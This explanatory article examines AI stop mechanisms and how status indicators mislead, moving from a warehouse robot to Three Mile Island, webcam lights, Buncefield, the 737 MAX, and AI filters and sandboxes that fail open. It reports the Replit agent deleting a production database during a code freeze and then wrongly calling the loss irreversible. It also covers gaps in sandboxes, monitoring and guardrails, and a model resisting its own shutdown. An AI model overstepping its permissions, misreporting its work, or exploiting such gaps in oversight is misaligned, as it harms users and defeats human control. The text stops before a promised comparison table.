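# Shutdown and override mechanisms for AI systems: how reliably they work and how status indicators mislead

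## What a stop mechanism and its status display consist of

A stop mechanism is everything between a person's decision to stop a machine or program and the moment it stops. It includes the button or command, the path the signal takes, and the part that cuts off the power or access the system needs. The red button on a factory machine is a familiar example. A status indicator is a light, label, icon or dashboard entry that people use to tell whether a protection is on. Both have long been used in factories, railways and aircraft. AI systems need both now that they move robots, make payments and delete files as well as write text.

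Experts differ on how hard it is to stop an AI system. In Hall's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI says that a factory has one big switch that shuts off all the machines, but that for AI such a switch is more an aspiration than a reality. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, says that a global cutoff is almost impossible, while a local one is technically trivial because one can unplug a cable. However, even a local stop mechanism has more parts than a cable.

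### A warehouse robot

One example is a robot that carries pallets around a warehouse. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, runs in a distant data centre and chooses where the robot goes. The robot has a red button on its body. A supervisor monitors the robot on a web dashboard, which has a "pause" control and a green label reading "protection active". The label is meant to assure staff that the robot's safeguards are on, including a laser scanner that halts the robot when someone steps into its path.

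Anyone who works near this robot needs to know whether the stop works and whether the display reports the robot's state correctly. Either can fail without the other. If the stop fails while the dashboard shows a halted robot, somebody may walk in front of it. The supervisor may use a broader stop that halts the whole warehouse if the robot has stopped but the dashboard still shows it moving.

The robot is invented, but it could use an interface published for real ones. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), from VDA, the German car industry's association, specifies the messages that warehouse robots exchange with the fleet software that directs them. VDA warns that the document is not a safety standard, but it is still a good guide to what happens when someone clicks "pause".

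### From the press to the display

A stop begins with a person noticing that something is wrong, and it can fail at that step. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running machines, recounts the death of a man who fell on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026. His shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes, though one case cannot prove that the campaign made the difference. Training does not fully solve the problem either. Perez cites a finding that pilots break off only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches they are required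 to abandon.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing. A red button within reach can meet these requirements. To use the dashboard control, a person needs a screen, a login and the right robot selected. Perez imagines an AI-controlled oven overheating with only a child at home, who can't stop it without an account. A visitor to the warehouse couldn't use the dashboard for the same reason, but could press the button.

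The signal then has to reach the machine. ISO divides emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output elements, any of which can break. Behind a red button there may be little more than a wire, but a click on "pause" passes through a browser, a web server, the fleet software, a wireless network and the robot's own controller. VDA tells designers to expect lost connections and messages on the wireless stretch, yet it has pause commands sent on a "best effort" basis, which means the network sends each command once without confirming that it arrived. The fleet software also releases the route a few points at a time. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives on to the last released point, even if a supervisor clicks "pause" during the outage.

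If the stop signal arrives, the mechanism must cut off something the robot needs in order to act. An emergency stop may do this by cutting power to the motors, in which case it fails if the relay's contacts have welded together. A pause works through the robot's controller. Under VDA's rules, a pause stops automatic driving immediately, without waiting for the robot to reach the next point on its route, but it halts other actions only if the manufacturer has listed them as pausable.

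The robot should now reach its safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does the least harm. Standing still with the power off is not always the safe state. ISO requires that an emergency stop create no additional hazards, and notes that brakes or magnetic clamps may therefore have to keep working. For example, a robot that holds its load with a magnet would drop it if the stop cut all power. Engineers categorize stops by how and when they remove power, and the category chosen determines the state the robot ends up in.

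A sensor, such as one that measures wheel rotation, has to confirm that the robot has stopped. Under VDA, a pause command is "running" while the robot prepares to comply, "finished" only once the robot is not moving and the pause is active, and "failed" if something prevents the pause, such as a hardware switch that takes precedence. "Moving" includes movement of the lifting gear as well as the wheels. The confirmation can still be wrong if a sensor is broken or if a programmer has the software mark the command "finished" as soon as it arrives.

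Last, the display should change. The robot sends a state message when something relevant happens, such as a pause or an emergency stop, and otherwise at least every 30 seconds. These messages are also sent on a best-effort basis. If the one announcing the stop is lost and nothing else prompts a new one, the dashboard can be wrong for up to 30 seconds. A lack of messages is also ambiguous, because a robot in low-power mode stops sending them by design.

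The status messages contain more detail than a green label shows. VDA provides separate entries for driving, for pausing, for an emergency stop and for an intrusion into the zone that the laser scanner watches. "Driving: false" does not cover lifting movements, so it can be correct while the fork is still coming down. "Paused: true" does not specify whether someone pushed a button on the robot or sent a command from a desk. A dashboard designer who reduces these entries to "protection active" discards most of this information. Even the full set carries no safety guarantee. The OPC Foundation, which publishes a data-exchange standard for industrial machines, specifies that the safety state a robot system reports is for information only and not for use in safety functions. The display can therefore be less rigorously engineered than the stop it describes.

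### Override, pause, emergency stop and shutdown

People use these four words loosely, and the differences matter when someone is standing next to the machine.

An override is a human command that takes precedence over what the automated system would otherwise do, and it doesn't have to switch anything off. In one mode of VDA's interface, a worker steers the robot from a control panel while the robot keeps its order in memory, and the robot continues with that order when the worker switches back to automatic. In the fully manual mode, the robot clears its order when it enters the mode. Both modes are overrides, and a worker who confuses them could be surprised when the robot sets off again.

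A pause suspends activity and keeps the task. It is weak protection because someone can lift it with another command. VDA allows a remote "resume" command to restart a robot that a person paused with a button on its body, if the operator has configured it that way. A technician who pressed that button to reach under the robot would be relying on nobody sending that command.

An emergency stop prevents this. ISO requires it to override all other functions in every operating mode and to stay in effect until a person deliberately resets it by releasing the device. Until then, no start command may take effect on the stopped operations, and the reset itself must not start the machine. A red button that only triggers a pause can look identical, so whether the example robot has an emergency stop or a pause button depends on what its builder made the button do.

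Shutdown, in the narrow sense, is an orderly end to operation, better suited to the end of a shift than to an accident. VDA's shutdown command works only on an idle robot, one with no route left and no action in progress. To shut down a busy robot, the supervisor would first have to cancel its order, and the robot may then drive on to the next point before it halts. Writers on AI use the word more widely. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer for policymakers, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji treat "kill switch" and "emergency shutdown system" as the same thing, a means of quickly shutting down whatever processes seem to be contributing to harm. A shutdown in that sense has to work on a busy system, because an idle one is seldom the source of the harm.

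### What happens when a part breaks

Every component in the chain will fail at some point, so designers have to decide in advance what happens when one does. A fail-safe design moves the system to its safe state when a foreseeable fault occurs. Perez describes automatic shutdown systems in chemical plants, which commonly move the plant towards its safe state if they lose power or their signal. Nitzberg proposed something similar for AI to Hall, in which each chip in a data centre would stop unless it received a message every minute. If an attacker or an accident blocked the messages, the chips would therefore stop.

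A safeguard fails open if the activity it guards continues when the safeguard breaks, and fails closed if the activity stops. When the example robot's laser scanner dies, the safeguard has failed open if the robot drives on and failed closed if it halts until someone repairs the scanner. One system can have safeguards of both kinds. The dashboard pause fails open when the network drops, at least until the released stretch of route ends. Permission to enter a controlled zone fails closed, because VDA requires a robot that gets no answer to treat its request as refused.

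Failing closed is not always the better choice. If the robot's permission expires while it is in such a zone, by default it stops and sends an error message. But VDA lets the operator have it carry on or leave the zone instead, presumably because a robot stranded in a crossing can be a hazard too.

Designers making these choices must guard against two opposite errors. The system may fail to stop when it should, because nobody pressed the button or because something in the chain broke. It may also stop when nothing is wrong, which is called a spurious stop. Spurious stops can injure people as well as waste time. For example, an escalator that halts abruptly can throw its riders. Measures against one error tend to make the other more likely. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority did not publicize its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and put up prominent signs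 only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in the steps. Nitzberg's chips would stop in an emergency, but also whenever a network fault delayed the message.

### The model and the harness

The language model that steers the robot only takes in and produces text, and on its own it answers once and stops. The software around it makes it an agent, a system that takes actions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, uses "harness" for the part that calls the model, carries out the actions specified in its output, feeds back the results and determines when the loop ends. Usage varies, and some developers keep a separate word, "scaffold", for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from. A broad definition is more useful for discussing how to stop an agent. In this sense,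 the harness is all the ordinary software that runs the model and turns its outputs into actions. In the warehouse, the model writes that pallet 12 should go to bay 4, and the harness turns this into an order that the fleet software sends to the robot.

A stop can therefore act on the harness, whatever the model writes. Perez applies this to the case that worries people most, a model that produces text resisting its own shutdown. The text has no effect until a program executes it, and people can halt that program like any other software, by revoking a credential (a password or digital key that gives access to an account), closing the account or cutting the connection. The argument is sound if the agent cannot reach those controls. But if the harness has permission to change its own settings or issue itself new keys, the model can trigger those actions as easily as a pallet move. For this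 reason, Perez holds that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

Halting the harness also leaves the robot with the orders it has already received. Under VDA's rules, it will drive to the last released point even if the harness, the model and the whole data centre are offline. The supervisor therefore needs one stop for the system that sends orders and another for the robot itself. A commercial AI service may have many more places where it can be stopped, from the chips to the network, each with its own owner. Feldgoise and colleagues want anyone who orders a shutdown to know who owns the relevant switch, how to reach them and how to verify that the intervention worked. In the warehouse, the dashboard may be the supervisor's only evidence of whether the robot has stopped.

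## What a status indicator measures

A programmer could base the dashboard's "protection active" label on any of several signals. The label would look the same in each case, but the faults it hides would differ. If it covers only the warehouse robot's laser scanner, it could turn green because a supervisor switched the scanner on in the settings, because the scanner is receiving power, because it is producing measurements, or because the robot stopped for a test object that morning.

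### From the command to the effect

An indicator that reads the settings is command-based, meaning it shows what someone ordered. It can reveal that a technician switched the scanner off for maintenance and forgot to switch it back on, but not that something went wrong after the command, such as a cut cable or a crashed program. Designers may still choose it because the software already holds the setting, so the indicator needs no extra sensor.

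Taking the signal from an intermediate part, such as the scanner's power supply, would reveal the cut cable. But the label would stay green if the scanner stopped measuring but still had power. This kind of indicator is easy to overrate because it does measure something, though not what staff want to know.

A state-based indicator takes its signal from a sensor that measures the resulting state. For the scanner, that could mean checking that new distance readings keep arriving and that the output that halts the motors works. The label would then turn off if the scanner died, but not if someone knocked the scanner out of position so that it pointed at the ceiling, because it would still produce distance readings. The extra sensor can also break and make the label wrong.

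The signal can also come from the effect itself, in this case the robot stopping for an obstacle. This is closest to what staff care about, and it would reveal the crooked scanner. However, the effect can be seen only when something is in the robot's way, so the evidence is as old as the last obstacle or test. The effect can also have other causes, since a robot that stands still in front of a test object may have a flat battery.

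Designers of software protections also choose whether an indicator shows a setting or what actually happened. For example, a harness may be set to hold an agent's file deletions until a person approves them, and a dashboard may show "approval required: on". If that entry is based only on the setting, it will still show "on" when a bug lets deletions skip approval. A count of deletions that ran without a matching approval would reveal the bug, but only after at least one file had been deleted.

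### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

The best-known failure of a command-based indicator happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed to let excess pressure out of the reactor's cooling system, but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. The valve's lamp in the control room went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut.

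The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator lamp showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve. The valve was opened by a solenoid, an electromagnet, when current flowed through it. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the position indicator on such valves showed only whether the solenoid had current. The lamp therefore went out when the current stopped, whether or not the valve had closed.

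The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until staff closed a second valve in the same pipe. Meanwhile, the operators had cut back the emergency cooling water because a misleading water-level reading led them to believe the system was too full. About half the reactor core melted.

The operators also had an indicator of the valve's effect, the temperature of the pipe downstream. It was high, as it would be if steam were escaping through the valve. But they knew that a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time and that nobody had repaired it. They were used to high readings, which made this one easy to dismiss.

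The plant's owners had added the lamp because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, but the lamp could not detect a repeat of that fault. The Commission wrote that the lamp contributed to the confusion, but it also found that the operators had no specific training in the dangers of water reaching boiling conditions in the core.

US rules changed afterwards. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the requirements for reactor applications include "direct indication of relief and safety valve position (open or closed)" in the control room. For the backup water supply of one reactor type, they require an indication of flow, which is an effect of the supply working. They also require an automatic display of which safety systems are operable and which ones someone has deliberately disabled. According to the NRC's *Task I.D*, part of its post-accident programme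 on control rooms, such a display could help prevent errors such as leaving a valve in the wrong position.

Acoustic sensors can detect an open valve by the sound of steam flowing through it. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests of such sensors by EPRI, the research institute of the US electric power industry. The sensors are similar to microphones, and technicians attach them to the outside of a valve or a nearby pipe. Engineers tested them on six common types of valve under simulated plant conditions and measured the background noise in two working plants. The signal was 100 to 1,000 times greater with the valve open than with it shut, which leaves plenty of room to set a threshold. Because the sensor detects flowing steam, an open valve with no pressure behind it would register as shut, but that error matters little to an operator worried about losing coolant.

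Regulators also planned for failures of the new sensors. An NRC (1981) document for one plant pairs the acoustic monitor on each valve with a backup temperature sensor (a thermocouple). If both failed on one valve while the acoustic monitor on the next valve still worked, the plant had seven days to make repairs before it had to begin shutting down. Rules the NRC published for another reactor let it keep running without its usual valve-position signal if staff can work out the position from temperatures, including that of the discharge pipe. Operators at Three Mile Island dismissed this kind of reading, so it is a sound fallback only where the valves don't leak.

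By 1985 the NRC had searched its event reports for cases where an indicator showed a valve as open when it was closed, or the reverse. It judged such errors too infrequent to justify relying only on checks at the valve itself. That is reassuring about control room indicators in general, but the search could find only errors that somebody had noticed and reported.

### How much a lit lamp is worth

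To compare the two kinds of indicator numerically, suppose that a protection is off 2% of the time when someone has commanded it on. That is realistic for a mechanical part. The NRC counted three relief valves that stuck open in about 150 actuations at plants of the same make as Three Mile Island, also a rate of 2%. With only three failures, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 6%.

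A command-based lamp lights whenever someone has given the command, whether or not the protection is on. The chance that the protection is off when the lamp is lit is therefore still 2%, and the lamp adds no information for anyone who already knew about the command.

Now suppose a sensor drives the lamp. It lights the lamp 99% of the time when the protection is on, and wrongly lights it 5% of the time when the protection is off. Out of 10,000 checks, the results would be as follows.

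| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Protection on | 9,702 | 98 | 9,800 |
| Protection off | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 9,712 | 288 | 10,000 |

The lamp is lit 9,712 times, and in 10 of those cases the protection is off. The same calculation as a formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

P(off | lit) = (0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.001

A lit lamp lowers the chance that the protection is off from 2% to about 0.1%, or from one in 50 to roughly one in 970. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the fact that the lamp lights in only 5% of the cases where the protection is off. If the lamp lit in 90% of the "on" cases instead of 99%, the chance that the protection was off when the lamp was lit would still be only 0.11%.

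The lower figure would cause problems when the lamp is dark. In the table, 190 of the 288 dark lamps are genuine, so about a third are false alarms. With the 90% sensor, 1,170 lamps would be dark and only 190 of them genuine, so about five out of six would be false alarms. Staff would probably learn to ignore them, as the operators at Three Mile Island discounted the hot pipe.

The 5% figure also depends on the sensor not failing together with the protection. If the laser scanner and the program that checks it run on the same computer, one crash could stop the scanner and leave the label frozen on green. If such faults raised the share of "off" cases with a lit lamp from 5% to 50%, the chance that the protection is off when the lamp is lit would be about 1%. That is half the chance with the command-based lamp, which needs no sensor.

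### The light beside the webcam

A laptop's camera light is dangerous if it is dark while the camera is on, whereas the warehouse label is dangerous if it is lit while the protection is off. Both pose the same design problem, which is to make the indicator match the actual state of what it reports on.

*iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) examined the cameras that Apple built into some MacBook laptops and iMac desktops until about 2008. Each camera had an image sensor and a small processor that passed the pictures to the computer. The processor could send the sensor a standby signal, meant to stop it from producing pictures. Apple connected the light to the same signal, so the light was off when the signal was on and lit when the signal was off. Because one wire controlled both, it seemed that the light would always be lit when the sensor was producing pictures.

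Software could make the camera's sensor capture video while the indicator light stayed dark, because it could change the settings that determined whether the sensor responded to the standby signal. Although the light's connection was a wire with no software in it, the light was a command-based indicator, meaning it showed whether the processor had sent the sensor a standby command. Brocker and Checkoway tested only this generation of cameras and made no claims about later ones.

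The simplest of several recommended designs for a camera's indicator light puts it on the same line as the sensor's power, so that one output supplies both. No setting can then make the sensor capture an image with the light off, because a sensor without power can't capture anything. The light may also be on when the sensor has power and nobody is recording, but that error doesn't harm privacy. The remaining weakness is that the light can burn out.

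Another design uses a small circuit to monitor the sensor's output and keep the light on if it has detected picture signals within the past few milliseconds. This is a more direct indication that the camera is producing pictures. But on many sensors, the settings can change what the output signals mean, so a careless designer could reintroduce the original flaw.

The shared power line also works for some protections. On a machine with a locking guard door, for example, an engineer can route the lamp's current through a contact that closes only when the bolt is fully engaged. The lamp then responds to the bolt without relying on software, though it would stay lit if the contact welded shut.

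Some laptop owners cover the webcam lens rather than rely on a status indicator. Anyone can see whether the cover is in place, but the owner has to remember to replace it after using the camera. In a survey of 200 people reported in *Smart Webcam Cover* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2021), 61.5% said they sometimes forgot to put the cover back.

### Old readings and dead lamps

A reading from a perfect sensor can still mislead if it is out of date. When the connection fails, many dashboards keep showing the last value they received, so a green label may reflect the robot's state before the fault. VDA's rules allow up to 30 seconds between messages, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 45 metres.

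The remedy for stale readings is to record when the sensor took each one and stop displaying it as current once it passes an age limit. The indicator then needs a third state for "unknown". If it has only green and red, the programmer has to decide in advance which to show when there is no information, and red is the cautious choice for a safeguard.

A heartbeat is a short message that the monitored system sends at fixed intervals, and the display treats a run of missing messages as a fault. Designers have to choose the interval and how many missed messages to tolerate. A strict limit produces false alarms when the network is slow, while a generous one leaves the display out of date for longer. If a separate background program sends the heartbeat, the messages can continue after the protection has frozen, and they then show only that the background program is running. A better heartbeat includes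 something that only a working protection could produce, such as the scanner's latest measurement and the time it was taken.

Lamps can fail, and the consequences depend on what an unlit lamp means. If a lit lamp means "protection on", a burnt-out bulb makes working protection look as if it were off, which wastes time but errs on the side of caution. At Three Mile Island, an unlit lamp meant that the valve had received its signal to close, so a burnt-out bulb would have looked the same as confirmation of that signal. Designers can avoid this ambiguity by using one lamp for open and another for closed, so that staff know something is wrong if both are dark.

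Control panels often have a lamp-test button, which lights every lamp so that staff can spot the dead ones. The button tests only the bulb and its wiring, so a lamp connected to the wrong signal still passes. To test the whole path from sensor to lamp, someone has to change the state that the sensor measures and see whether the lamp changes to match. This check is part of the periodic proof tests that engineers carry out on protection systems.

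### Emergency stop buttons that look live

An emergency stop button is also an indicator, because people take its red colour to mean that pressing it will stop the machine. This may be untrue on a control panel that workers can unplug or carry around. The button looks the same whether or not the panel is connected.

Hoist Magazine, a trade publication on lifting equipment, describes how a passer-by who notices an emergency might pick up a wireless controller near the machine. An untrained person can't tell whether the controller is active, or even which machine it belongs to, and may waste time pressing buttons that do nothing. According to the magazine, members of the standards committees reasoned that a wireless controller's stop button need not be marked as an emergency stop, because its trained operator knows which button to use. Leaving off the marking avoids misleading a passer-by when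 the controller is inactive, but it also makes a working stop button harder for them to recognize.

A note in an earlier edition of ISO's emergency stop standard (ISO, 1996) advised care to avoid confusion between active and inactive devices. The current edition requires measures against such confusion where emergency stops are on detachable or wireless control stations, according to IFA, a German institute for occupational safety. One option is a button that lights up when it is active and is red only while lit.

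IFA concludes from this that if illumination makes the button red, the illumination is itself a safety function, and engineers must build it to the standards for safety equipment. A faulty light can hurt people. Someone may press a dead button because the light stayed on after the panel lost its connection, or run past a working button to look for another because its light failed.

### Whether people notice, and what they conclude

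An accurate indicator is of little use if nobody looks at it. In 2008 the Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania began giving students MacBooks with software that let officials take pictures through the cameras. Brocker and Checkoway report that officials captured more than 30,000 images over 18 months. The green camera light flashed with each picture. Some teachers were worried enough to cover their own lenses, but the flashes did not quickly end the practice.

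In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues measured how often people notice a webcam's indicator light. They told 98 participants that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each person spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a video on a laptop with a blue light beside the camera. At a random moment, the light came on and the camera recorded for ten seconds. Participants then filled in a paper test at the same desk, and the camera recorded for another ten seconds.

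Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened. Only 28% mentioned the light or the camera for the computer task, and nobody did for the paper test. When participants chose from a list of possible events, the figures rose to 45% and 5%. A list can prompt people to claim things they did not see, so the researchers also checked the recordings and found that 49% of participants looked at the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper test, which supports the higher figures. The type of computer task made no statistically significant difference.

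People who noticed the light didn't always understand it. Of the 44 people who selected the light from the list for the computer task, 20 did not also select the option saying that the camera was recording. Some of them may not have realized that they could tick more than one answer. In a separate online survey by the same researchers, 19 of 492 people remembered their camera light coming on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen attributed it to normal behaviour or human error. The other was a victim of malicious software that demanded money.

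A second experiment, with 81 people, tested a more conspicuous indicator. For 44 of them, a translucent red camera symbol also filled the screen, blinked three times, then shrank into a corner and kept blinking. When shown the list, 93% of this group reported seeing the symbol during the computer task, while 41% of the others reported seeing the ordinary light. During the paper test, the figures were 59% and 5%. Understanding did not improve in the same way. In the computer task, 25% of those who had the symbol reported that the camera was recording, compared with 38% of those who had only the light, a difference that could be due to chance.

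The symbol differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so the experiment can't show which of these made it more noticeable. All participants did the computer task first, but Portnoff and colleagues found little sign that the order affected the results. People noticed the symbol most, but it was also easier to falsify. The researchers drew it with software, so an intruder who controlled the computer could remove it, whereas a light on the sensor's power line would be much harder to suppress. A designer can use both, with the symbol to attract attention and the wired light as the more reliable evidence.

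These results don't transfer directly to a warehouse. A supervisor whose job includes watching a dashboard should notice more than someone absorbed in a video, but a label that goes dark may be harder to notice than a light that comes on. If a supervisor noticed a dark label only 45% of the time, the sensor-driven lamp in the calculation above would alert them to about 43% of failures, even though the lamp responds to 95%.

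People can also see an indicator, read it correctly and still misunderstand what the machine is doing. The human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods described this problem among airline pilots in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). A mode is a setting that determines how automation responds to a given input. An autopilot may hold a speed in one mode and a rate of descent in another. Sarter and Woods found that pilots could lose track of the active mode, especially when the automation had changed it without a direct command, for example on reaching a set altitude. The cockpit displayed the active mode, but often only as a short abbreviation that pilots had to look for and interpret. Researchers call the resulting error mode confusion.

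An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set an angle of descent but set a rate of descent instead, which took the aircraft down about four times as fast. The same dial set either one, depending on the mode. The display showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", so the number the crew saw was correct for the active mode. Airbus later changed the display to show the rate with all four digits, so that pilots could tell the two settings apart at a glance.

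## Protections that are on only in part

A "protection active" label can show only on or off, but the protection usually has several parts, and some can be missing while the rest work. For example, a warehouse robot's laser scanner might be running while a forgotten test setting keeps it from stopping the motors, or it might cover the front of the robot but not the back. The indicator can then mislead staff about the protection as a whole, even if it is accurate about the part it measures.

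### The unlocked switch at Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. A gauge displayed the tank's fuel level in the control room, and a separate high-level switch was meant to sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines if the tank became too full. The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. and kept showing the same level while the tank filled, and the switch did not respond.

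The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), a report by the British regulators for major accident hazards, explains how a test lever could disable the alarm switch on a petrol tank. The tank had an internal lid that floated on the petrol. If the lid rose far enough, it lifted a weight, which raised a magnet and triggered the switch. The lever let maintenance staff test the alarm without filling the tank. The switch worked normally with the lever horizontal, and raising the lever set off the alarm circuit just as a rising lid would. Lowering the lever disabled the switch. It could go that low only because the same device could also be used to detect low fuel levels, and staff tested that function by pushing the lever down.

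A padlock should have held the lever horizontal between tests. The manufacturer did not explain this to the company that installed the switch. The installer's staff, who seem to have thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, did not fit one. After the periodic tests, the lever stayed either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. The switch could therefore pass a test and be left disabled, and a record of the pass would have been correct only for the moment when the lever was up.

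The lower position had no use on this tank. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. The pin is better than a padlock or a warning light because it works even if nobody remembers to fasten a lock or looks at a light.

The depot also appeared to have more protections than it did. The gauge's three alarms were set at different fuel levels, but all relied on the same reading, so none could sound once the gauge stuck. The control room screen displayed a red "stop" button for closing the valves at the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. The regulators thought a working button might have helped, although the valves could have taken several minutes to close.

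### The alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

A protection can also depend on a part that many customers don't have. The Boeing 737 MAX has two vanes that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the readings differ, one of the vanes may be faulty, and Boeing intended every MAX to have a cockpit alert for this. But the plane's software linked the alert to an optional display of the angle. According to Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* (2019), only about one-fifth of buyers chose the display. The alert could never light up on the other aircraft, including the two that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

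On these aircraft, an unlit alert could mean that the vanes agreed or that the alert did not work, and pilots could not tell which from the cockpit. The fault would have been easy to miss in testing, because the alert worked on aircraft with the optional display. Boeing's engineers found the fault in 2017, but the company decided the alert was not necessary for safe flight and did not tell the airlines or the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

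After the first crash, Boeing sent operators a bulletin that described the alert as working only on aircraft with the optional display, according to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019). Boeing told the FAA about its 2017 finding only after that. The bulletin corrected the documentation, but pilots still had to remember which version of the aircraft they were flying.

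The missing alert does not by itself explain the crashes. Boeing's *737 MAX Software Update* describes the alert as extra context for working out why the two pilots' displays show different speeds and altitudes. A working alert would have given the crews another clue, but it would not have corrected the faulty reading or stopped the flight-control software acting on it. Boeing still decided to make the alert independent of the optional display before the MAX returned to service, according to ASDNews (2019).

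### AI filters and sandboxes that fail open

AI products often have protections that fail open. One example is the content filter on Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service that developers use to build AI models into their applications. The filter uses other models to check each prompt and answer for harmful material. According to the April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or takes too long, the request still completes without filtering.

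The developer's program then receives the answer with status code 200, which means success. The only sign of trouble is an error entry in the reply's filter results, with a message that the contents are not filtered. Unless the developer shows this entry to the application's users, an unfiltered answer looks to them like any other.

Microsoft advises developers to check for the error. A program that finds it can withhold the answer, so the application fails closed even though the service fails open. However, a developer who has not read this advice may never write the check. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, several programmers reported the error, and one had been getting it for four days.

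Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a protection with a similar default. The agent runs commands on the user's computer, and a sandbox can limit which files and internet addresses those commands reach. The operating system enforces these limits, so they apply regardless of what the model writes. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the sandbox is off unless someone turns it on. If it is on but cannot start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. The sandbox does not work directly on Windows, so Windows users have to run Claude Code inside WSL2, a Linux environment, to use it.

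A settings file that contains "sandbox enabled" is a command-based indicator, because it reads the same whether or not the sandbox started. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation page *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* mentions that Claude Code shows a warning before it continues without protection. The October version describes the same default without mentioning a warning, though Claude Code may still show one. Users can also open a panel that lists missing packages. Neither the warning nor the panel helps much when the agent is working unattended.

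Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox by asking Claude to run commands that the sandbox should block, such as creating a file in a forbidden folder. If the file appears, the sandbox is not working. Claude has to run the command, because commands that users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox and would create the file even if Claude's own commands were confined.

Vendors have a practical reason to choose these defaults, since failing open keeps the product working when a protection breaks. That may be acceptable for an application that summarizes a company's own meeting notes, where an unfiltered answer would probably do little harm, but it would be a poor choice for a homework helper used by children.

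### Activity that a protection never covered

A protection can work perfectly and still cover only part of what a system does. Claude Code's sandbox covers the commands the agent runs, but not its built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow separate permission rules. Some helper programs also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine, which isolates it from the rest of the computer.

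A protection may apply to one system but not another, which makes coverage harder to judge. Microsoft lets developers combine controls into a named "guardrail" and assign it to both a model and an agent. One of these controls checks whether an answer is supported by the source documents. According to the June 2026 documentation, this control takes effect for the model but was not yet supported for the agent. A developer who looked only at the guardrail's list of controls would overestimate the agent's protection.

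An agent's guardrail also replaces the model's guardrail, so the agent loses any control that only the model's guardrail has. A developer who adds a guardrail to an agent could therefore remove a protection without intending to.

Monitoring can have similar gaps. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

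Partial coverage can be sensible, since checking everything costs money and slows work down. The label should then specify what is covered. "Agent's commands sandboxed", unlike "sandbox on", would remind a user that the sandbox does not cover the file-editing tools.

### The code freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent not to make changes without his permission. Lemkin then wrote on X that the agent had deleted his production database. The database held the application's live data, with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

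Some software teams enforce a code freeze with a setting that makes the system reject changes. Lemkin's freeze was text included with the model's other instructions. The agent still had permission to alter the database, so nothing outside the model blocked the wrong command. An instruction can make a harmful action less likely, because models usually follow instructions, but it does not limit the damage when they don't. If the agent's database account had been read-only during the freeze, the database would have rejected the command.

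The agent's account of the damage was also unreliable. Lemkin reported that its messages called the deletion irreversible, but he was able to restore the data. A model's text about a system's state is a poor status indicator unless the model has just checked that state, and even then the text can be wrong.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistake during development would damage only a test copy. Masad also said Replit was working on a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan changes but not make them. Both measures restrict what the agent can do, regardless of the model's output.

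### What one light can show about ten protections

Dashboards often use a single light to summarize several protections. Suppose that the warehouse robot has ten, that each is engaged 99% of the time, and that they fail independently. The chance that all ten are engaged at a given moment is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

At least one protection is therefore missing 9.6% of the time, or about 35 days a year. For all ten to be engaged together 99% of the time, each would have to be engaged about 99.9% of the time.

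How informative a green light is depends on what its designer connected it to. The table compares three designs, assuming that the sensors are perfect and nobody switches the setting off.

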